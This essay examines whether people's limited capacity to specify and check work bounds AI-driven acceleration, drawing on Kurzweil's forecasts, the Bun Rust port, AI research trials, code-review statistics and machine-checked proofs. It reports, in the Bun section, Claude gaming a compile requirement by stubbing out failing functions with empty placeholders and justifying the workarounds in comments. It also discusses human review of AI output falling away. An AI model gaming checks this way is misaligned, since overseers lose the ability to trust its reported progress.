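In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted changes in daily life from the performance of computers and attached dates to them, so his reasoning can be graded. For the 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers each judged up to 105 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, producing 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

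Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had done better. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers graded 172 statements, each working through them in a different random order, and found about as many right as wrong. Kurzweil has claimed 86 per cent accuracy, but for a different list of predictions.

The volunteers who graded the predictions were self-selected, and a simple percentage gives every statement the same weight. They rated as most accurate the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. Several of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, so one mistaken expectation lowered Kurzweil's score repeatedly. The grading also counts a forecast that comes true five years late as false, although predicting changes consistently too early would be a milder failure than predicting the wrong direction.

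Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions bear on the bound claim. He expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, but they did not. People already had the technology but lacked a reason to use it until the pandemic in 2020, when huge numbers of meetings and classes moved online within weeks.

### Discoveries in 2026

The newest evidence covers the period in which AI systems began to make discoveries themselves. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of discoveries in three fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of slope around January 2026. They warn that errors probably remain in the agents' work.

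The sharpest change was in cyber security, where researchers report flaws that attackers could exploit. The table covers a file-transfer tool (cURL), an encryption library (OpenSSL), a web browser (Firefox) and Microsoft's products. The fourth column shows the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to date shown | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited or linked to AI |
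|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 69% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a separate count in which serious flaws rose steeply from late March, around the time Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model. But the rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by 10 per cent over the previous six months, compared with 45 per cent for all reported flaws. Attackers may not have caught up yet.

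Mathematics probably accelerated too, though less clearly. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, an online archive of papers, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. A count of papers does not measure their value, so Cunningham and Rush also checked well-known lists of open problems. AI helped solve three of these problems in 2026, which is too few to establish a rate. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, to which AI helped find a counterexample.

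Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. The best proved bound for multiplying large matrices has barely improved since 1990. AI systems have set records in public contests to train small neural networks quickly, but their gains were not unusually large. Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle, because AI companies report using their models to find such improvements. The companies may be keeping the results to themselves, or people may have spent far more money searching for security flaws than for better algorithms. General indices of AI ability cannot show whether discovery is accelerating, because they measure what models can do, not how many discoveries people have made with them.

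The cyber security figures count against the simplest form of the bound claim, in which discovery can speed up only as more people do it. Anthropic says, in a passage METR quotes, that engineers with no security training asked its model to find flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR also notes that fields whose progress can be measured by a single number usually have easy ways to check a result. For example, an attack either works or fails, and a computer can time a faster algorithm. Public records are therefore most likely to show acceleration where human checking is the smallest obstacle. They provide much less evidence about physics, chemistry and biology, where other scientists have to judge whether a result is any good.

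## Whether a short instruction can direct a large result

A short statement in a programming language can direct a lot of machine work because other people have already made the choices at the levels beneath it. A one-sentence request to a language model can now produce a program thousands of lines long, but that program may need thousands of choices that nobody has made yet. If only people can make those choices well, then human capacity to specify and direct technology still limits how fast it can change. If machines can make them well too, one person could direct a huge amount of work with very few words.

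### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist and early cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much selection a task requires. Suppose a hundred different faults can upset a machine, and any given response leads to a different result for each fault. An operator who always responds in the same way will get a hundred different results. With ten responses to choose from, he can at best reduce the results to ten, and he needs a hundred responses to get the same result every time. Ashby called the number of different states something can be in its "variety", and his law of requisite variety is that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows.

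Variety can also be measured in bits. One bit is the amount of choice in a single yes-or-no question, so choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. A hundred faults have 6.6 bits of variety. Ten responses can remove 3.3 bits, leaving 3.3 bits, or ten possible results.

The law seems to favour the bound claim, because a person has few responses and a complicated technology can go wrong in many ways. But Ashby also argued that people can amplify their power of selection, much as they use machines to amplify physical strength. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. A person can select a machine, which can then do further selecting.

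Hiring works in a similar way. Suppose a hospital manager picks one doctor from a thousand applicants, a choice of about 10 bits. If the doctor then makes 10,000 decisions over the next few years, each among eight treatments, the manager's choice has led to 30,000 bits of further choices.

The extra 29,990 bits came from the doctor's training and the patients' symptoms. The manager could choose only among the thousand courses of treatment that the thousand applicants would have followed. If no applicant would have treated patients as he wanted, his 10 bits could not have changed that. In general, an instruction of n bits can select from at most 2ⁿ results, so 20 bits can select one of about a million, however large each result is. A short instruction can therefore direct a large result if something else supplies the remaining details in a way the person would accept.

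### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people can supply about 10 bits a second through their behaviour, although their senses take in around a billion. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the measure is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Slow fingers do not explain this figure, because people are similarly slow at memorising. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise its arrangement, which is one of about 2⁶⁵ and so carries about 65 bits. A record holder did this in roughly 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who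 learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in 17.7 bits a second.

The estimate is rough. Rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate for reading is 28 to 45, and for speech it was 39 in one study of 17 languages.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected, in a *New York Times* column by Zimmer (2024), that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He said including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, quantifies the objection by calculating that it takes about 465 bits a second to describe a person's posture. The calculation assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible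 positions, recorded ten times a second.

That figure treats every position as an independent choice, but a joint's position a tenth of a second ago largely predicts its current one. Zheng and Meister also count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing the same key slightly harder, which adds nothing to the rate because the text stays the same. Posture matters to a gymnast's task, but a person cannot use unconscious balance to specify what a program should do.

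If anything, 10 bits a second overestimates how fast people can specify what they want. The typist copies a text somebody else wrote, and the card player knows exactly what she has to memorise, but a person deciding what a program should do often has to stop and think.

Faster connections between brains and computers may not help much. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to overcome the slowness of communicating through one's fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough. Their argument applies less clearly to Kurzweil's proposal, in which the added machinery would do some of the thinking as well as carry messages.

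### The Bun port

A programming project from May 2026 shows how much a person can direct at this rate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner supervised the work alone, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model running at a time. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would otherwise have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product.

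The table compares the information in the old program with the most one person could have supplied. It assumes 40 characters a line on average, one bit a character, and a person who gives instructions for eight hours a day without pausing.

| | Calculation | Million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the old program | 535,496 lines × 40 characters × 1 bit | 21.4 |
| One person for 11 days at 10 bits a second | 316,800 seconds × 10 | 3.2 |
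| One person for 11 days at 39 bits a second | 316,800 seconds × 39 | 12.4 |
| Three hours of conversation at 10 bits a second | 10,800 seconds × 10 | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, one person could have supplied about 15 per cent of the information in the program, or 58 per cent at the rate measured for speech. The weakest assumption is that each character carries one bit, because that estimate is for English prose and code may be more predictable. If each character carried 0.15 bits, one person could have supplied about all of the information at 10 bits a second.

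Before the work began, Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. That conversation could have carried only about 0.5% of the information in the old program. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read what the system produced, looked for problems, and changed the instructions when he found one.

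Most of the remaining information came from the old program. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour, so each of the 1,448 Zig files showed what its Rust counterpart had to do. The Rust code might hold tens of millions of bits for a reader who had never seen Bun, but far fewer for one who had the Zig version. The model's training supplied general knowledge of both languages, so Sumner did not have to explain Rust.

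Bun's tests served as a further specification. They make more than a million checks of what the program does, and because Bun's developers had written them in a third language, they worked on the new version without translation. A failed test showed roughly where something was wrong. Rust's compiler had provided the same kind of feedback earlier, when it reported about 16,000 violations of the language's rules, which had to be fixed before the program could be built. The system received all this feedback without using any of Sumner's 10 bits a second.

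When Sumner's instructions left a choice open, Claude did not always choose what he wanted. At one stage he asked for every part of the program to compile. Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments explaining its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. His original request had allowed many results, including useless ones, and a person had to notice those and rule them out.

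The tests did not cover everything either. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which the port broke something that had worked, and says his team has fixed them all. In one, the translation left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The old program contained the right value, but no test caught the error in the new version.

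Sumner contributed more than a short request. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" and pointed to its trial runs and its use of AI systems to criticise each other's work. Sumner designed about 50 repeating procedures and tried the translation on three files before starting on the rest. In Ashby's terms, he selected a process that would do most of the remaining selection.

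Speed also made the specification easier to follow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a conventional rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because some engineers keep adding features to the old program while others copy it. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the original had little time to change.

The port is strong evidence that one person can direct far more work than they could spell out, but it began with a specification that people had spent years producing. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, starting in 2021, and the project had been collecting tests and corrections ever since. A new program of the same size would have no earlier version to copy. Its owner could leave many details to the model, which has learned how programmers usually do things, much as the firms in Brooks's account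 settled for standard payroll packages. That works well when the usual choice is good enough, but less well when the project is meant to do something new.

### Research questions with no answer to copy

Research is a harder test because the instruction is a question and the machine has no answer to match. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents each paper's main question without its findings. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. Each paper's authors then graded what the agents wrote.

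One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and an additional computing allowance for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing at the end. Of the eleven collaborators who reported what they had expected before the trial, nine had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

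The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found some minor results interesting and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five hours, and had used only about a third of its budget by the end. The other agent tried a few signals from inside its model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example" fallacy.

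The agents thus came up with reasonable options but chose badly among them. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents sometimes responded by running further experiments, but mostly they narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than reconsidering the whole approach. The reviewer listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

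Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers. Their trial cannot show whether its reviewer was reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another member of the group, had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that people would keep a large role in specifying and supervising AI's work. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests on newer models. The result is good evidence that in mid-2026 the ability to do research engineering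 did not give AI the judgement to direct a project, but it is little help in predicting how long that will last.

Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research, which requires this judgement, and how much depends on improving known measurements. If most of it comes from improving known measurements, agents could speed up the companies' work considerably without learning to choose good questions.

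### Who specifies the tasks

In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on "well-specified tasks" at about twice its earlier rate, the AI policy writer Dean Ball asked in his newsletter Hyperdimensional who was specifying those tasks. He suspected that it was usually human researchers, working towards objectives set by human managers and executives.

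Ball distinguished two kinds of recursive self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. Ball thought weak recursion was the historical norm and was happening in AI on a large and growing scale, but he saw almost no evidence of strong recursion.

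He works at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and also uses AI to speed up its own research, so his employer has an interest in people seeing such work as normal. He wrote that the post did not represent the company's views, and he did not use the distinction to dismiss the risks. He thought weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever within about a year, and he wanted laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

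Ball was guessing about who specifies the tasks inside Anthropic, and the company had removed a lot of information from the public version of METR's report. Even if he was right, his distinction leaves room for very different amounts of human direction. A researcher might write a ten-page plan for an AI system to follow, or approve one the system had written. Neither would be strong recursion, because a person takes part in the planning, but the researcher directs much less of the work in the second case.

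In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio gives a reason why AI might improve faster at carrying out tasks than at choosing them. Salvaggio points out that companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. This works well for code and mathematics, but it doesn't directly train models to decide which problem is worth solving, where there is no correct answer to check.

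Salvaggio cites the trial by Kirgis and colleagues as support, but he overstates its findings when he writes that the agents did not take feedback. The agents did respond to criticism, though usually superficially. Salvaggio argues more broadly that any system that improves itself needs some signal to replace human judgement, and that a signal that works for one task may not work for another.

### Learning to choose research directions

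The opposing view is that choosing well is a skill machines can learn from results. Nobody can mark a research idea as right or wrong when someone proposes it, but a year later it may be clear whether it worked. A company that has kept records of its ideas and their outcomes could train a model on them to predict which new ideas will succeed. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and AI research has many clear measures of success.

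They also cite some early evidence. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, found that in some situations AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. Anthropic's report on its own models found that, in some situations, they also predicted more accurately than human experts which next steps were worth taking.

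Even a moderately good predictor could be valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and can test only 20. If it chooses at random, it will find two good ideas on average. Now suppose a model selects 70 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones, giving 25 ideas, seven of them good. Testing 20 of these at random would find 5.6 good ideas on average. That is almost three times as many from the same number of experiments, even though most of the selected ideas would fail.

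Directing research takes more than predicting the outcome of an idea. Somebody also has to propose the idea, decide what would count as success, and recognise when a project is failing. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues were quite good at proposing ideas but did worst at recognising failing projects.

Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that autonomously found better solutions than human experts to the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. But Kirgis and colleagues note that a computer scored each attempt by the performance of the resulting model, so people had already specified what a good solution was.

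In another trial, a system generated its own ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues report that, in what appears to be the same trial, the system's developers submitted three papers and one scored high enough for acceptance. Peer review is also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. These results show that AI systems can sometimes carry a small project from idea to paper, but not that they can do so reliably.

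If machines had better research judgement, the bound claim would be considerably weaker, because people could state a broad aim and leave the questions, methods and priorities to the machines. But this would not settle where the aim comes from. A model trained to pick ideas that improve a benchmark learns what improves the benchmark, and people may later decide that they wanted something else. A model could also learn people's aims from their past choices, but it would still need them to confirm its guesses, especially about kinds of choices they had never made before. A programmer guessing what one of Brooks's clients wants needs the same confirmation.

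People could keep the final decision and still contribute very little to it. If an AI system proposes ten research programmes and a manager picks one, the manager has supplied about 3.3 bits of information. That may be enough if the proposals differ in ways that matter and the manager understands the differences. But if the system has left out the programme the manager would have wanted most, even a careful choice among the ten will miss it.

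## Whether people can check what machines produce

When people wrote every line of a program, their writing speed limited how much code anyone had to check. AI systems have largely removed that limit, so checking could now set the pace, but only if people insist on checking results before they use them.

### The cost of making and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that what limits growth in an economy full of AI agents is "human verification bandwidth". Their model gives each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

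cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay / expert's experience

Complexity is the amount of information a task requires, and knowledge includes a firm's private data as well as what is public. The delay is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. It ranges from milliseconds for a programming error caught by a compiler to years for an investment in a new company. Experienced people can often judge a result sooner, but they charge more. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times the wage, checking costs 50 per cent more. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but does not change the cost of checking.

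In the model, a firm automates a task if a machine costs less than a worker, and checks the result if verification costs less than a set budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are cheaper | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Machines are not cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

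Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This figure can understate the danger. Suppose machines can cheaply do six tasks out of ten and people can afford to check five, but only three tasks are in both groups. The gap is one task in ten, but three tasks in ten are in the runaway risk zone, meaning machines can do them cheaply and people can't afford to check them.

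The gap between what machines can produce and what people can check is expected to widen as computing gets cheaper. Automation also removes the junior jobs in which people gain the experience to check other work, and experts who correct machines produce records that help train the machines that replace them.

In the model, unchecked machine output adds nothing to production. It uses up resources, and it may score well on whatever a firm measures without being what anyone wanted. Firms may still use it, because other people bear part of the damage from faulty work. Suppose a machine does 100 jobs, each worth $10 if done correctly, and each faulty one causes $50 of damage. If 20 are faulty, the correct jobs are worth $800 and the faulty ones cause $1,000 of damage, so society loses $200 overall. But a firm that pays for only a fifth of the damage makes $600.

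If only five jobs are faulty, society gains $950 and loses $250, so the assumption that unchecked output has no value is too strong. How much harm unchecked output does depends on how often machines make mistakes and how much those mistakes cost.

Nobody has tested the model empirically, although Catalini and colleagues call its predictions testable. Their definition of verification makes a test harder, because they count any check a machine can carry out, such as running a standard test on a program, as execution. Verification is then whatever checking is left to people, and a defender of the model can say it is still scarce however much checking machines take over. A fair test would fix a list of checks in advance and measure how many human hours they took as output grew.

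### What a firm can do about a queue

Suppose a firm's reviewers can check 100 changes to its software a day, and its programmers produce 90. If AI doubles production to 180, the backlog grows by 80 changes a day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 1,600 changes, and a new one waits 16 days for review.

The firm could limit production to the 100 changes a day its reviewers can handle, but then doubling the speed of programming would raise output by only 11 per cent. It could check less, either by letting 80 changes a day through unread or by spending a little over half as long on every change. It could also automate the checking, but the machine would have to approve or reject 80 changes a day without passing them to a person. Hiring is slower, since the firm would need 80 per cent more reviewers who knew its software.

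Checking sets the pace only if the firm produces less. Amdahl's law describes that case, because it assumes that every step still gets done.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

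The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to check.

The company mostly handled the extra work by checking less and automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the table applies the human review figures to both numbers.

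| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed more changes than before, and commented on about two-thirds more. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

Review caused some delay. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But review did not stop output from doubling, because the company let much of the work skip human reviewers. Late in the period, it began approving some changes automatically.

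He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and after AI-written changes, developers made bug fixes no more often than they added new features. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because lenient reviewers merge more pull requests.

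The drop in the share of pull requests that were reversed is also less reassuring than it looks. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and the share fell only because the total number of pull requests grew faster. None of these measures would reveal a fault that nobody has noticed yet, and people were reading a smaller share of the code.

The company is probably not typical. It set no limit on spending on AI tools, and it had many new projects, where the gains were largest. Developers also chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold at the level of use in April 2026. The 2.09-fold rise is larger because it also includes changes across the whole company. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and the second figure was not statistically significant. He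 and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Pull requests also measure only activity, so doubling their number does not show that the company's software became twice as useful.

Code reviews in public software projects suggest that the pattern extends beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

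The study's "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once, had a review rate below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

People may take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code. By contrast, He and colleagues found a longer wait and no such difference in the number of rounds.

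### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, to estimate how much three generations of AI tools had raised output. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180 per cent.

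The gains were much smaller closer to the finished product. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, reports increases of 50 per cent in projects and 30 per cent in releases. The trade publication LeadDev puts the increase in releases at 20 per cent and also gives figures for lines of code and pull requests.

| Kind of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
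| Releases | 20–30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by weak links, meaning that human work at other steps holds back the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for this elasticity, with equal weights for the amounts of machine effort M and human effort H,

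output = (½M⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human and machine effort both start at 1 and machine effort doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. Unless people also do more, output can never rise more than 26 per cent above its starting level, however much machine effort grows. The equal weights are illustrative, and a larger weight for machines would raise the limit.

This is good evidence that human effort still limits software production, but it doesn't show that review is the main limit. Commits rose 2.8-fold and pull requests only 1.65-fold, so most of the gain in commits disappeared before a reviewer saw the code. Some developers may have been checking the code themselves. Others may have saved their work more often without producing more, or had trouble combining the pieces. From pull request to release, where colleagues do most of their reviewing, the gain fell only from 1.65-fold to between 1.2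 and 1.3.

Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Slow code review cannot explain the lack of increased use, because these apps had already reached the market. Few people may have wanted the new apps, or people may not have had time for more.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

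In mathematics, machines can do much more of the checking. Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof after other experts read it. The programming language Lean requires the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof to be written in a formal notation. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel does not have to find the proof, so it can be far simpler than an AI system that does.

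If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. But the statement may not be the one people had in mind. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If the formal version leaves out the word "prime", the kernel will accept a proof of something obvious. A similar problem arises if the formal version assumes conditions that nothing can satisfy, because any conclusion follows from them.

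People can check what a theorem states much faster than they can check its proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model, that claim results on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one whose claimed result limits where the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, can equal zero. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result takes up nine lines. The statement uses a definition from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to be misleading.

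About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those proofs matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such withdrawals and repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

### How mathematicians have checked the results

Results without a Lean proof still need expert readers. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts have formal proofs, which leaves 419. If each took an expert two weeks, one person would need about 16 years to read them all, while 100 people could finish in about two months. Dividing the work is harder than this suggests, because only a few people may know enough about a given problem.

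Some papers also depend on others in the same release. One claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any single method can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86 per cent.

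Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worried mainly about the ones without Lean proofs.

Poor writing slows checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight into the bin.

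A Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader could have studied the paper without learning why the Lean proof works.

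OpenAI has also delayed a release for human checking. In late October, it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The fastest check so far was of a much longer proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it.

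Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

1. **The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles without errors.** Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
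4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

People needed mathematical judgement mainly for the statement, and they had exercised it before the proof existed. They could certify the result in a day because others had spent years building Mathlib and the checking programs. A claim in a new field, with definitions nobody had vetted, would take longer.

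Understanding the proof is taking much longer than certifying it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and had found no errors by 21 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, 2026). He also used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers, which reached 265 pages within two days. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further assumptions but does not prove, and it takes some of the argument from the Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

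Mathematicians can use a result without understanding its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report from late November, adds that the proof had still not passed review. If it turns out to be wrong, any work that relies on it will need rechecking.

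Checking a proof with a kernel also doesn't show whether the result matters. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's release included claimed solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had compiled that ranking. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had chosen some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

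These cases are evidence that reliable work doesn't always have to wait for people to read it. They also show that people can have good reason to trust a result they don't understand well enough to explain or build on. But people who can't follow a field's results will find it harder to decide what the field should do next.

### Machines that check machines

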